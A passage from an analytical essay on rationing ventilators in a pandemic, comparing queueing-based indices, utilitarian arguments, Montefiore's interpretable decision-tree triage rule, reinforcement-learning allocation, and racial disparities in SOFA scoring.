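where h is the cost of the wait itself, θ (theta) is the rate at which such callers hang up and p is the loss when one does. For ventilators, a death is the only loss that counts, so h is zero, θ is the rate at which waiting patients die and p is the chance of survival that the death throws away.

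Queueing theorists have a modified rule for queues that people leave, which ranks them by cμ/θ instead of cμ. *Ergodic control of multi-class M/M/N+M queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2014) cites a proof that this rule minimises the long-run average cost in a very large system, where random fluctuations average out. Putting c = θp into it gives

cμ/θ = θpμ/θ = pμ

The death rate cancels, leaving the chance of survival multiplied by the rate at which patients finish with the ventilator. This product is ISP-LU, the chance of survival divided by the expected days of use.

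If patients like A die at a rate of 2 a day without a ventilator, c is 1.4, and if they die at a rate of 0.5 a day, c is 0.35. With a μ of 1/20, the c-mu rule scores A at 0.07 in the first case and 0.0175 in the second, so it favours patients who would die soonest without a ventilator. The modified rule scores A at 0.035 in both. In a constant shortage, some patients will die waiting whatever the order. Whether they die within hours or days doesn't change the total number of deaths, so only the number of survivors per ventilator-day matters.

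Real shortages ease, and urgency then matters. Suppose one ventilator is free now and another will be free in two days. One patient will die tonight without a ventilator, and another can manage on an oxygen mask for three days. Treating the urgent patient first lets both get a ventilator in time, even if the other patient has the higher ISP-LU.

A rule can also act on urgency too late. Li and colleagues describe jobs that incur no penalty for delay until a deadline and a large one afterwards. The generalised c-mu rule, which uses each job's penalty at the present moment, gives these jobs priority only once they have missed the deadline, which is no help to a patient whose deadline is death. Their alternative uses the expected penalty some time ahead, looking further ahead when the system is busier, and it did better in their simulations.

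Waiting patients also get worse, which changes their place in the ranking. *Waiting time analysis in a finite-capacity multi-server systems with dynamic priorities* (2026) models a queue where patients without priority can gain it while they wait. In one of its examples, a patient in 20th place who may still gain priority has a shorter average wait than one in 20th place who already has it. A ranking that staff calculate only once, on arrival, does not reflect these changes.

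When the shortage ends matters just as much. B's shorter stay is useful only if somebody needs the ventilator when B comes off it after seven days. If the shortage will be over by then, giving the ventilator to A saves 0.7 lives on average and giving it to B saves 0.5. The simulated shortage in New York lasted 15 days on average, so ranking by survival alone would have been better for a pair like this during roughly the last seven days. Staff in the middle of a surge can't know whether they have reached that point.

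The benefit of any ranking depends on how often patients die because they don't get a ventilator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Health Care Resources* (2023) compares a lottery, SOFA and a rule learned by a neural network when there are enough ventilators for about half the patients who need them. When 70% of unmet requests led to an early death, survival was 84.9% under the lottery, 89.1% under SOFA and 91.8% under the learned rule. When only 10% did, survival was 94.3%, 95.9% and 96.4%, and the learned rule's lead over SOFA fell from 2.7 percentage points to 0.5.

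### The ethical case for counting days

Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, make the moral case for considering how long each patient will need a ventilator. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one expected to do the most good. If one patient needs a ventilator for four weeks and four others need it for one week each, doctors can save either one person or four, so they should take the length of use into account. The three philosophers do not claim that utilitarianism is the whole of ethics, but they want societies that reject its answer to know how many more people will die as a result.

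They make the same argument about staff. If a heart-lung machine takes three staff to run and a ventilator takes one, the hospital could ventilate three patients with the staff needed for one patient on a heart-lung machine. If nurses run out before ventilators do in a surge, an index that divides by ventilator-days would therefore be based on the wrong resource.

Their proposed algorithm starts with the patients who have the highest chance of survival and need the shortest treatment. It uses life expectancy and quality of life only if there are too few ventilators for everyone with at least a moderate chance of survival. On this view, length of use is less contentious than many other criteria because a doctor can count days without judging whose life is worth more.

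At least one published proposal accounts, crudely, for how long patients will need intensive care. *Prioritization of intensive medical treatment places*, written in German, ranks medical patients by SOFA and chronic illness once every ventilator bed is full. It ranks surgical patients by the urgency of their operation, and gives them higher priority if they are expected to need intensive care for 48 hours or less.

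Other protocols do not indirectly rank patients by length of ventilator use. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* covers 225 patients whom a protocol had sorted into priority levels on admission. Time on a ventilator was longest in level P2 and shortest in the next level, P3, so it did not rise or fall steadily with priority.

### Patients who recover slowly

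Counting ventilator days takes ventilators from people whose only disadvantage is that they heal slowly. Patient A has the best chance of survival of the three in the table but comes last under ISP-LU.

Dong and Ibrahim (2021) proved an extreme consequence of this kind of ranking in *On the SRPT Scheduling Discipline in Many-Server Queues with Impatient Customers*. They studied queues that always serve whoever has the least service time remaining, while others give up and leave. In a very large system with more demand than it can meet, no other order serves more people, but people are served at once if they need less time than a certain threshold and never served if they need more.

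Their formula gives the size of both effects. If demand is 40% above capacity and patients need ten days on average, with times following the exponential distribution assumed in the simplest queueing models, first-come-first-served would treat 71% of patients and shortest-first would treat 92%. Under shortest-first, the other 8%, who need more than about 25 days, would not get a ventilator, however good their chances. ISP-LU also counts survival, so it would not exclude these patients quite so strictly, but a patient who needs 25 days would need an exceptional survival advantage to stay near the front of the queue.

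The 8% would not be a random sample of the sick. COVID-19 patients in New York stayed on ventilators about five times as long as the pre-pandemic patients studied by Wunsch and colleagues, so a typical pre-pandemic patient with the same chance of survival would score about five times as high under ISP-LU. A hospital using it in a pandemic would rank most patients with the pandemic disease behind people recovering from surgery or an overdose. This might well save the most lives, but it would be hard to defend to the families of the patients ranked lower.

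The index can also favor patients who are likely to die. A patient with a 10% chance of survival who will probably die or recover within a day scores 10 survivors per 100 ventilator-days, ahead of B's 7.1. Treating such patients would save the most lives if there were an endless supply of them. If there is only one, the hospital gives a day of ventilation to someone who will probably die, and B may not survive the wait. Requiring a minimum chance of survival would prevent this, but the hospital would have to justify another cut-off.

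Philosophers raise a more general objection, that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons by adding up gains to different people as if they belonged to one. Savulescu and colleagues reply that the objection can be avoided by adding up only comparable goods, such as lives. This works well against the charge that many trivial benefits could outweigh one life, since the four patients who need a week each stand to lose as much as the one who needs four weeks. But it leaves a difficulty specific to ventilators, which is that the four usually don't arrive together. The doctor sees one of them and the patient who needs four weeks, and the other three are expected over the coming weeks. For Savulescu and colleagues this changes nothing, because "Statistical lives matter as much as identifiable lives." But those three will need ventilators only if the surge continues, so a doctor who refuses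 someone a ventilator today for their sake is relying on a forecast of the epidemic as well as of the patient.

To support their algorithm, the philosophers cite a survey on scarce intensive-care beds for infants, in which members of the public largely chose to save the greater number and the infant with the better chance of survival. The survey had no question about two patients with equal chances and different lengths of stay.

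Patients who are recovering slowly on a ventilator might do better under ISP-LU than under New York's rule. At reassessment, the index should divide by only the days still to come, since the days already used can't be recovered. In the 2023 simulation, about 60% of the long-stay patients who lost a ventilator for not improving enough had survived in reality, compared with 40% of new arrivals in the red group. If a new arrival needs ten days, the long-stay patient has the higher index unless he or she needs more than about 15 further days. A model would have to predict whether such patients usually need longer than that.

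### When the forecast of days is wrong

Of the two forecasts, the one for ventilator days is weaker, and Villar and colleagues' best model had an AUC of only 0.71.

Prediction errors affect which ranking is best. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) analyses a queue where each job's class determines how long it takes, and a model predicts the class. Ranking jobs as if the predictions were correct is not the best policy. The paper's corrected version of the c-mu rule uses the model's error rates to work out the mix of true classes in each predicted class.

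The correction can be large. Suppose half of all patients need seven days and half need 20, and a model puts 70% of each kind in the right group. The patients it labels as short stays then need 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 20 = 10.9 days on average, and those it labels as long stays need 16.1. B, labelled short, now scores 4.6 survivors per 100 ventilator-days, and A, labelled long, scores 4.3. B's score was double A's before the correction and is now about 5% higher. If the model is right only 65% of the time, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.71 implies when errors fall evenly on the two groups, A moves ahead of B. Ranking this pair by survival alone then gives the same order as the corrected index, and staff could do it with one model instead of two.

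Anderson and colleagues partly anticipated this. They fed the uncertainty of the predictions into the queue along with the predictions themselves, and found ISP-LU to be robust. This is a good reply to the claim that uncertainty alone rules out counting days. It is less reassuring for other hospitals, because uncertainty estimated from one medical centre's records does not account for different practices in taking patients off ventilators, or for a new treatment that shortens everyone's stay.

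Savulescu and colleagues would start treatment when the prognosis is uncertain and withdraw it if the patient does badly, since some patients with an apparently poor prognosis do well. They see no moral difference between withholding a ventilator and withdrawing one. A trial of treatment would improve the forecasts of both survival and time on the ventilator, but it uses ventilator-days, and families and doctors who find withdrawing a ventilator worse than withholding one would have to accept withdrawal as routine.

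### One number for two reasons

A patient with a 70% chance of survival who needs 14 days on a ventilator and a patient with a 35% chance who needs 7 days both score 5 survivors per 100 ventilator-days. If both lose the ventilator to a patient who scores 6, the first loses it because of slow recovery and the second because of a poor prognosis, but the index alone does not show this difference. A family would reasonably want to know the reason, and might accept one but not the other.

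Hospitals could partly address this by reporting the two forecasts beside the index. A doctor could then tell the first family that their relative had a good chance of survival but would need the ventilator for two weeks while others were waiting. The family would next ask why the model expected two weeks, and the doctor could answer only if someone could interpret the model. SOFA-P is easier to explain because the reason is a score above a published cut-off, and each point comes from a named organ. Clinicians want explainable rules for other reasons too, but the ratio adds a difficulty by combining two sets of clinical reasons into one figure.

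An index that staff cannot inspect might also hide unequal treatment of racial groups. Anderson and colleagues found that ISP-LU saved more lives than SOFA-P and ISP while limiting racial disparity in who gets into the priority queue. They call this a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one thing better and nothing worse. If that holds elsewhere, a hospital choosing among these three rules would not have to choose between saving more lives and treating racial groups more evenly.

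The result may depend on the city. SOFA bands gave Black patients fewer ventilators in the Chicago simulation but not in the Rochester one, so replacing SOFA could reduce disparity more in some hospitals than in others. Patients with priority can also die waiting for a ventilator, so comparing who enters the priority queue would not detect differences in who survives the wait.

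## Computing a triage rule that fits in a small decision tree

ISP-LU starts from two forecasts and leaves staff to explain the result. Researchers can instead require the rule to be a few yes-or-no questions that a doctor can answer at the bedside, then have a computer search for the questions that save the most lives. Grand-Clément, Chan, Goyal and Chuang did this in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, using records from Montefiore in the Bronx. They also computed a policy without this restriction. The difference in deaths between the two policies is an estimate of how many more patients die because the rule is kept simple.

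### One patient and three decisions

The team modeled a patient's time on a ventilator as a Markov decision process, in which decisions are repeated and the patient's next state depends on the current state and the action taken. Doctors decide at triage, 48 hours and 120 hours, the times set by New York's rule. A state is the patient's condition at one of those times, such as a SOFA score of 9 that has fallen since the last check. The doctor can maintain the patient on the ventilator or exclude them. Maintained patients reach the next check in a new state unless they die or are discharged first. Excluded patients nearly always die.

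Researchers estimate the chances of moving between states from hospital records. If 100 patients had a score of 8 at triage and 20 of them had a 10 two days later, the estimated probability of that move is 20%. The model ignores earlier history, so it gives a patient whose score fell from 15 to 9 the same prospects as one whose score fell from 10 to 9, unless the researchers add more detail to the state.

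Every path ends in death or survival, and each ending has a cost:

cost of a death = C × ρ^k, divided by γ if the patient was excluded

cost of a survival = ρ^k, multiplied by γ if the patient was excluded

The exponent k is 0 if the patient's last decision came at triage, 1 if at 48 hours and 2 if at 120 hours. The main results use C = 100, ρ (rho) = 1.1 and γ (gamma) = 1.5, according to *Robust and Interpretable Sequential Decision-Making for Healthcare* (Grand-Clément, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes the study. These values give the following costs.

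| Last decision | Cost if the patient dies | Cost if the patient lives |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded at triage | 66.7 | 1.5 |
| Excluded at 48 hours | 73.3 | 1.65 |
| Excluded at 120 hours | 80.7 | 1.82 |
| Maintained at triage | 100 | 1 |
| Maintained at 48 hours | 110 | 1.1 |
| Maintained at 120 hours | 121 | 1.21 |

The model follows one patient and does not count free ventilators, so its costs must represent scarcity. If every death had the same cost, the policy with the lowest cost would be to maintain everyone, because exclusion is nearly always fatal. Dividing by γ makes the cost of a death without a ventilator a third lower than that of a death on one, because a patient who dies on a ventilator has used a machine that someone else could have used. The factor ρ raises the cost of each later stage, so a death after a long stay has the highest cost.

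The costs imply a cut-off for risk. If an excluded patient is certain to die, exclusion at triage costs 66.7. Maintaining a patient who will die or go home before the next check costs 100m + (1 − m), where m is the risk of death on the ventilator. The two costs are equal when m is about 66%, and above that risk exclusion costs less. With γ = 2 the cut-off would be about 50%. One weakness is that the cut-off stays the same whether the hospital is short five ventilators or a hundred. The team's presentation of the work lists rules that adapt to capacity as a future project.

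Grand-Clément varied γ from 1 to 5 and ρ from 1 to 5, and reported that the trees changed only at ρ = 5. This is surprising at the low end, because when both factors are 1, a death carries the same penalty with or without a ventilator, so excluding patients has no benefit in the model.

### Fitting the trees backwards

Without the restriction to trees, the best policy is easy to compute. The computer starts with the last decision, at 120 hours. For each state, it picks the action with the lower expected loss, maintaining or excluding the patient. It then uses those losses to find the best action in each state at 48 hours, and then at triage. The result is a long list with an action for every state. The list could call for maintaining patients with a score of 9, excluding those with a 10 and maintaining those with an 11, if the records favor those actions.

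A tree policy has one small decision tree for each decision time, and every patient who reaches the same end point (a leaf) gets the same action. Computing the unrestricted policy and then fitting trees to imitate it can fail, because that policy's early decisions rely on later decisions that a tree can't represent.

For example, suppose that excluding a group of patients at triage costs 67. If doctors maintain them instead, half will be doing well at 48 hours and half badly, but both halves will have the same SOFA score. The costs at 48 hours are invented.

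| Patients at 48 hours | Cost of maintaining | Cost of excluding |
|---|---|---|
| Doing well | 30 | 73 |
| Doing badly | 110 | 73 |

Excluding the whole group at triage has a cost of 67. The unrestricted policy does better by giving everyone ventilators at triage. Because it can distinguish the two halves, it then maintains the first and excludes the second, for an average cost of 51.5. A tree that uses only SOFA must treat both halves alike, and its best choice is to maintain everyone, for an average cost of 70. A triage tree copied from the unrestricted policy therefore makes the wrong decision, even though it matches that policy exactly at triage.

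The team's algorithm avoids this by putting the trees into the backward calculation:

1. At 120 hours, calculate the expected cost of each action in each state.
2. Fit a small tree that keeps the total cost low, so that a costly mistake counts for more than a cheap one.
3. Assume that doctors will follow this tree, and recalculate the cost of each state at 120 hours.
4. Use those costs to fit the tree for 48 hours, then repeat for triage.

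In the example, step 3 would give the group a cost of 70 at 48 hours, and the triage tree would correctly exclude it.

The procedure still doesn't guarantee the best possible trees. Which tree is best at 120 hours depends on which patients are still on ventilators then, and this depends on earlier trees that the algorithm has not yet fitted. Grand-Clément proves that the best tree policy can depend on the mix of patients who arrive, and even on what happened to a patient before the current state. If a tree can't distinguish two kinds of patient who need opposite decisions, it should use the decision that suits whichever kind makes up nearly all the patients. A tree that works well in one hospital may therefore do badly in another with a different mix, even if a given patient would have the same prospects in both. The unrestricted policy doesn't have this problem, because it handles each state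 separately.

Finding the best tree is hard even for a single decision. Grand-Clément shows that this problem is equivalent to finding the best classification tree for a set of labelled examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1970s to be NP-complete. No known method solves every such problem quickly as the number of possible questions grows. Limiting the tree's depth helps a great deal because it leaves far fewer possible paths. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026), a paper on tree rules for business and policy decisions, gives a formula for the number of paths. With 12 patient characteristics that each take five values, there are about 1,700 paths with at most two questions, and over two billion with no limit.

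The difficulty disappears for the simplest triage rules. If a rule uses a single SOFA cut-off at each of the three decision times, there are 25 possible cut-offs each time, counting "never exclude", and 15,625 possible rules. A computer could replay the surge under every one of them.

*The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026), a more recent paper about sharing computing capacity among requests to a language model, does fit trees to an optimal policy computed beforehand. It weights each mistake by how often the state comes up and how much the mistake worsens the outcome, so it doesn't treat all mistakes as equal. But it calculates the harm from a mistake by assuming that the optimal policy makes all the later decisions, which was the source of the error in the example. The paper then simulates the finished tree to measure its actual performance, which would reveal such an error but not correct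 it. Imitation is probably safe when the tree stays so close to the optimal policy that their later decisions rarely differ.

### Deaths with 180 ventilators

The records cover 807 patients with confirmed COVID-19 on ventilators at Montefiore's three acute-care hospitals between 1 March and 27 May 2020, of whom 543 died. The hospitals never used more than 253 ventilators at once and never had to ration them. The team replayed the surge in two-hour steps with fewer machines, and assumed that an excluded patient would die 99% of the time and otherwise have the outcome in the records. With 180 ventilators, about 71% of peak use, the average results were as follows.

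| Rule | Deaths | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| First-come-first-served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Tree policy using SOFA | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Policy without the tree restriction | 568.5 | 25.5 |

New York's rule saved only 2.4 more lives than first-come-first-served. Grand-Clément and the Montefiore clinicians published this comparison separately in *Quantifying Utilitarian Outcomes to Inform Triage Ethics* (2022). In the thesis, Grand-Clément concludes that the benefits of ranking patients may not outweigh the moral harms of rationing. The simulation probably makes New York's rule look better than it is, because it applies only the checks at 48 and 120 hours. In the replay by Walsh and colleagues, the later checks took ventilators from many long-stay patients who had survived.

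The main result in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of presentation slides by Grand-Clément, Chan and colleagues, is that simple rules can cut excess deaths by 25% compared with both New York's rule and first-come-first-served. At 180 ventilators, the tree cuts excess deaths by 22% compared with New York's rule (8.8 out of 39.9) and by 26% compared with first-come-first-served (11.2 out of 42.3), so 25% is a fair round figure. The tree cuts total deaths by only 1.5% compared with New York's rule, because most of these patients died even with a ventilator.

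The tree policy results in 574.1 deaths, 5.6 more than the 568.5 under the unrestricted policy. The difference is 0.7% of the patients, or 2.1% of the 264 who survived in reality. The tree achieves 61% of the unrestricted policy's improvement over New York's rule.

The simulation may understate or overstate how much better a more complex policy would do than the tree. The unrestricted policy is optimal only in a model that follows one patient at a time, and a policy that considered everyone waiting and the number of free machines might save more lives than either that policy or the tree. But the same records supplied both the model's probabilities and the patients for the simulation. A policy with a separate action for every state can fit chance patterns in those records far more closely than a tree with a single cut-off can, so some of its lead would probably disappear with new patients.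 The slides by Grand-Clément and colleagues list tests on other groups of patients as future work.

### The resulting rule

The SOFA tree has one question at each decision time. It excludes patients with a score of 11 or more at triage, and those with a score of 10 or more at 48 and 120 hours. The computer could also use whether the score was falling, but the final trees do not include this.

A patient who scores 10 at triage, 9 at 48 hours and 8 at 120 hours is steadily improving, but New York's rule puts this patient in the yellow group, then red, then blue. The tree maintains the patient every time. It would also maintain a patient who stays at 9 throughout, whom New York's rule would move to blue at the first check. Because the tree doesn't require improvement, it avoids much of the harm to stable patients that Walsh and colleagues found, but it also lets a patient whose score never reaches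 10 stay on a ventilator indefinitely while others go without.

The triage cut-off of 11 would have affected very few patients, because the average score at intubation was 3.7, with a standard deviation of about 3. The average rose to 6.3 at 48 hours and was 5.9 at 120 hours, and nearly all the sorting would happen at those checks. According to the slides, patients who may not benefit from a ventilator are easier to identify at reassessment than at triage. The slides recommend withdrawing more ventilators rather than refusing more at the start. This may save more lives, but it makes the rule depend on withdrawal, the decision that many doctors and families find hardest to accept.

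The tree excluded an average of 191.7 patients and caused 31.1 excess deaths. At a 99% death rate without a ventilator, about 31 of those patients, or roughly one in six, would have lived with one. First-come-first-served ignores a patient's condition, so the patients it refuses should survive on a ventilator about as often as the whole group, whose survival rate was 33%. Its 42.3 excess deaths therefore correspond to about 130 refusals. The tree excludes about 60 more patients than first-come-first-served but causes 11 fewer deaths, because the patients it excludes are much less likely to survive.

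New York's rule caused almost as many excess deaths as first-come-first-served, so it was worse than the tree at sparing patients who would have lived. The replay by Walsh and colleagues had results in the same direction.

### One death rate for every excluded patient

The 99% death rate is an assumption, and Grand-Clément acknowledges that the true rate may vary between patients, and between those refused a ventilator at triage and those taken off one later. The thesis therefore repeats the simulation with death rates of 90%, 70% and 50%.

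A single rate scales every rule's excess deaths by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change, as in the similar check in the 2026 simulation by Walsh and colleagues. At a rate of 50%, excess deaths are about 20.2 under New York's rule, 21.4 under first-come-first-served, 15.7 under the tree and 12.9 under the unrestricted policy. The tree still results in 22% fewer excess deaths than New York's rule, though the difference shrinks from 8.8 deaths to 4.4.

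The ranking of the rules could change if the death rate without a ventilator varied between patients. New York's rule withdraws ventilators from some patients with moderate, stable scores, who may be more likely to survive without them, while the tree withdraws them only from patients scoring 10 or more. About 40 of the patients excluded by New York's rule would have survived with a ventilator. If 23% of those 40 also survived without one, while the tree's excluded patients still died 99% of the time, the two rules would cause equal numbers of excess deaths. Nobody knows whether 23% is realistic.

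### Why adding age did not help at Montefiore

In Rochester, Herington and colleagues found that ranking by age bands saved more lives than any SOFA rule they tried. Age also predicted death better than SOFA in several COVID-19 studies. The Montefiore team gave the algorithm age as well as SOFA and found no benefit. The thesis is inconsistent on this point. The introduction to its chapter on New York's rule says that including age and chronic illness could save slightly more lives, while the slides say that including them may not be beneficial.

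Age helps predict death in the Montefiore records. Patients who died were 66.4 years old on average and survivors were 60.0, with a standard deviation of about 13 years in each group. First SOFA scores averaged 4.1 in patients who died and 3.2 in survivors, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the values were normally distributed, these differences would give an AUC of about 0.64 for age and 0.58 for SOFA. Chronic illness separates the groups about as well as age does. Half of the patients who died had kidney disease, compared with a quarter of those who lived.

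Age was hard to include in the method because a Markov decision process needs an estimate of what happens next in every state. The 25 SOFA scores from 0 to 24, each either falling or not, make 50 states at a reassessment, and dividing each into eight age bands makes 400. With at most 807 patients, many states would have one patient or none. A regression needs only one weight for age, which it can estimate from all the patients together.

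To have enough patients in each state, the team grouped similar patients into clusters and treated each cluster as a single state. This makes the probabilities steadier but hides differences between patients in the same cluster. If a 58-year-old and a 74-year-old share a cluster, the model gives them the same prospects, and a tree fitted to the model can't recover the difference in their prospects.

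The resulting trees used age only to separate patients under 80 from those 80 and over. At triage, younger patients had priority if they scored below 10, and older patients only if they scored below 8. Perhaps one patient in eight at Montefiore was over 80, so the trees did not distinguish most patients by age. A 45-year-old and a 75-year-old with the same score had equal priority. The trees relied on age much less than ten-year bands or the combined score of Hermsen and colleagues do.

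The age trees also excluded more people, an average of 233.5 compared with 191.7 for the SOFA tree. The one-patient model reduces the penalty for every death without a ventilator by a third, whether or not anyone is waiting for one. In the simulation, an extra exclusion saves a life only if the ventilator goes to someone who would not otherwise have received one and who then survives. Excluding 42 more patients can easily cause as many deaths as better sorting prevents.

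With 807 Montefiore patients, this method could not use age to save more lives, but that is little evidence about whether age improves triage rules in general. A larger simulation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2023) gives stronger evidence against using age. It used 11,773 ventilated admissions to one health system between March 2020 and January 2023, only 12% of them with COVID-19. When there were ventilators for about half of peak demand and none could be withdrawn from a patient, favouring the youngest saved slightly more lives than a lottery but clearly fewer than SOFA bands. When the rule reassigned every ventilator daily, favouring the youngest did worse than a lottery, probably because younger arrivals displaced older patients who were already recovering.

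The type of illness probably explains some of the disagreement, because SOFA predicted death better than age among American intensive-care patients before the pandemic. It can't explain all of it, since two-thirds of the Rochester patients did not have COVID-19 either. Total SOFA scores also averaged about 9 in Li and colleagues' records but below 4 in Rochester, so it was harder to separate patients there by score.

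### A neural network for the same decision

Li and colleagues also used a Markov decision process, but theirs covers the whole hospital. A state includes every patient's condition and who is on a ventilator, and an action is a choice of who gets the machines that day. A hospital with 100 beds would have 2^100 combinations of ventilated and unventilated patients, too many to list, so the team used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from simulated experience which actions lead to good results.

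In the training simulation, the network earns 1 point for each patient discharged alive and loses 1 point for each death and 0.1 for each ventilator in use. The ventilator penalty plays a similar role to ρ and γ in the Montefiore model. For each patient, the network estimates the future score with and without a ventilator, and the available ventilators go to the patients with the largest differences. One version also has a penalty for uneven allocation between racial groups.

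The team trained the network on 5,455 admissions up to July 2021 and tested it on 5,271 admissions from October 2021 onwards. Testing on later patients is stricter than the Montefiore test, though all the patients came from a single health system. The table shows how many patients survived with 40 ventilators and a peak demand of 85, for every 1,000 who would have survived without a shortage.

| Rule | No withdrawals | Daily reassessment |
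|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 752 | 831 |
| Montefiore tree (SOFA, age and body mass index) | 762 | not tested |
| Youngest first | 772 | 814 |
| SOFA bands | 809 | 879 |
| SOFA, chronic illness and age | 820 | 885 |
| Network that considers one patient at a time | 834 | not tested |
| Network that considers all patients, with fairness penalty | 854 | 905 |

Li and colleagues found that the Montefiore tree did barely better than a lottery, but they tested the version with age and body mass index, not the SOFA tree that had beaten New York's rule at Montefiore. They also tested it without withdrawals, although nearly all the sorting in the SOFA tree happens at reassessment. The algorithm had chosen its cut-offs for patients with an average score below 4 at intubation, and these won't necessarily suit patients who average 9. Grand-Clément proved this dependence on patient mix. The result is good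 evidence that a hospital shouldn't copy another hospital's tree, but only weak evidence against computing a new tree for each hospital.

The network that considered one patient at a time saved 14 more patients per 1,000 than the best simple rule. Considering all patients together, with the fairness penalty, saved another 20. At Montefiore, the SOFA tree saved 882 patients per 1,000 and the unrestricted policy saved 903, a difference of 21. Ignoring the other patients in the hospital, as the Montefiore model does, may therefore lose about as many lives as restricting the rule to a tree. This comparison is rough because the two hospitals had different shortages and different patients.

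The network is much harder to explain than the tree. It uses 38 measurements, and because it compares everyone in the hospital, a patient's priority can fall when somebody else's test results change. The team trained 85 separate networks, one for each possible number of ventilators, so if one ventilator broke down, the hospital would have to switch to a network that might rank the same patients differently. A doctor could tell a family the network's result but couldn't give a reason that the family could check.

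Nobody appears to have computed the best small decision tree for Li and colleagues' patients, so we can't tell from the table how much of the network's advantage a well-chosen simple rule could match. Their strongest simple rule is a modified official protocol, and no algorithm had tuned its cut-offs to these patients.

### Newer ways to compute small trees

Since Grand-Clément and colleagues' paper, computer scientists have made it easier to compute decision trees for Markov decision processes. *SPOT* (2025) presents a framework for computing tree policies at larger scale, and *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) focuses on small trees, though neither paper is about triage.

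*dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set a permitted loss in performance, ε (epsilon), and builds a smaller tree that provably stays within that loss of the optimal policy. The trees are orders of magnitude smaller than those from earlier tools. Kinská and colleagues note that shrinking a tree is risky because leaving out a single crucial case can make the whole policy wrong.

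For triage, this would reverse the order of the Montefiore study, which fixed the form of the rule and then measured the deaths. A health department could decide to accept at most three extra deaths per 1,000 patients to get a rule staff can read, and the program would look for a small tree within that limit. If the tree were still too big to use at the bedside, the department would know that its limit was too strict for a simple rule.

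The guarantee holds only within the model, however. If the risk of death estimated from the records for patients with a score of 9 is 60% but the true risk is 70%, a tree within three deaths of the model's optimum could be much further from the true optimum. With 807 patients, errors of that size are likely in the rarer states, and their effect could easily exceed the 5.6-death gap between the tree and the unrestricted policy.

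Trees are also hard to learn directly from patient records because the records lack patients who needed a ventilator and went without one. The problem is smaller for drugs. The University of Colorado's *Machine learning could help reduce hospitalizations by nearly 30% during a pandemic* describes a study of scarce COVID-19 medication in which machine learning substantially reduced the expected number of hospitalisations. Many patients who could have had such drugs never received them, so researchers can compare treated and untreated patients, though they must consider why doctors treated some and not others. For ventilators, any tree-fitting program would have to assume a death rate for the patients it excludes.

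## Race, disability and age in triage rules

None of the official rules compared so far uses a patient's race. They can still give Black patients lower priority, because the factors they use are distributed differently across racial groups.

Chronic kidney disease is the clearest example of a condition that can lower a patient's triage priority through SOFA. The score measures kidney function by creatinine, so a patient whose creatinine is always about 3.6 mg/dL has 3 points before falling ill. If an infection adds 5 points from other organs, the total is 8, which is yellow under New York's rule. Someone with healthy kidneys and the same infection scores 5 and is red, the higher priority. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, found a history of kidney disease in 20.4% of Black intensive-care admissions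 and 11.9% of white ones. Black people also have higher creatinine on average than white people with equal kidney function.

Points for chronic illness also disadvantage Black patients. In the same records, the points in White and Lo's framework lowered the priority of 9.6% of Black admissions and 6.8% of white ones.

Time on a ventilator also matters in rules that use time trials or divide by length of use. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* reports that Black patients in six Boston-area hospitals spent a median of 15 days on a ventilator, compared with 8 for white patients. Under ISP-LU, a patient who needs 15 days scores about half as much as one who needs 8 and has the same chance of survival. Much of the gap in ventilator time probably reflects differences in disease, since 72% of the Black patients and 32% of the white patients had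 COVID-19.

These examples lead to two complaints. One is that the score is wrong about Black patients, who survive more often than white patients with the same total. Correcting that error should both save lives and be fairer. The other is that, even if the score is right, Black patients arrive sicker because of poverty, worse housing and worse access to care. White, Lo and Peek, in *Is considering social determinants of health ethically permissible for fair allocation*, argue for this reason that ranking patients only by their chance of survival would make existing disparities worse. *Frailty Triage*, which discusses rationing by frailty, describes the feeling that such patients are "doubly disadvantaged", once by poor health and again by losing treatment because of it. Correcting for this second problem gives some ventilators to people who are less likely to survive, so fewer patients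 survive overall.

### SOFA in Black and white patients

Miller and colleagues looked for the first problem in 111,885 intensive-care admissions to 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015, including 16,688 admissions of Black patients. They took each organ's worst value from the 24 hours before and after admission and compared deaths in hospital. The median SOFA score was 4 in both groups. They sorted the patients into the SOFA bands of three published rules, from Pennsylvania (White and Lo's), New York and Maryland. The rules set their boundaries at different scores, so subtracting one rule's top band from another's gives death rates for narrower ranges.

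| SOFA score | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 6–7 | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| 9–11 | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 12 or more | 50.1% | 47.7% |

At scores up to 8, Black patients died less often than white patients with the same score. At scores from 9 to 11 they died more often, though this difference could be due to chance. In New York's top band, Black patients had 30% lower odds of death after adjustment for differences between hospitals.

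The kidney score accounted for part of this. Black patients had lower odds of death than white patients with the same kidney score (odds ratio 0.91), but higher odds than white patients with the same clotting score (1.09). The odds did not differ significantly at equal lung, liver, circulation or brain scores.

To estimate how many people this would harm, the team raised the cut-offs for Black patients by 2 points, the amount needed for those who qualified to have the same odds of death as the white patients who qualified. In a shortage so severe that only the top band received care, the unadjusted cut-offs would have wrongly left out 15.6% of Black admissions under Pennsylvania's rule, 9.0% under New York's and 6.5% under Maryland's. In a mild shortage, Pennsylvania's rule would have wrongly left out 2.3% of Black admissions, but these made up more than half of all the Black admissions it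 refused.

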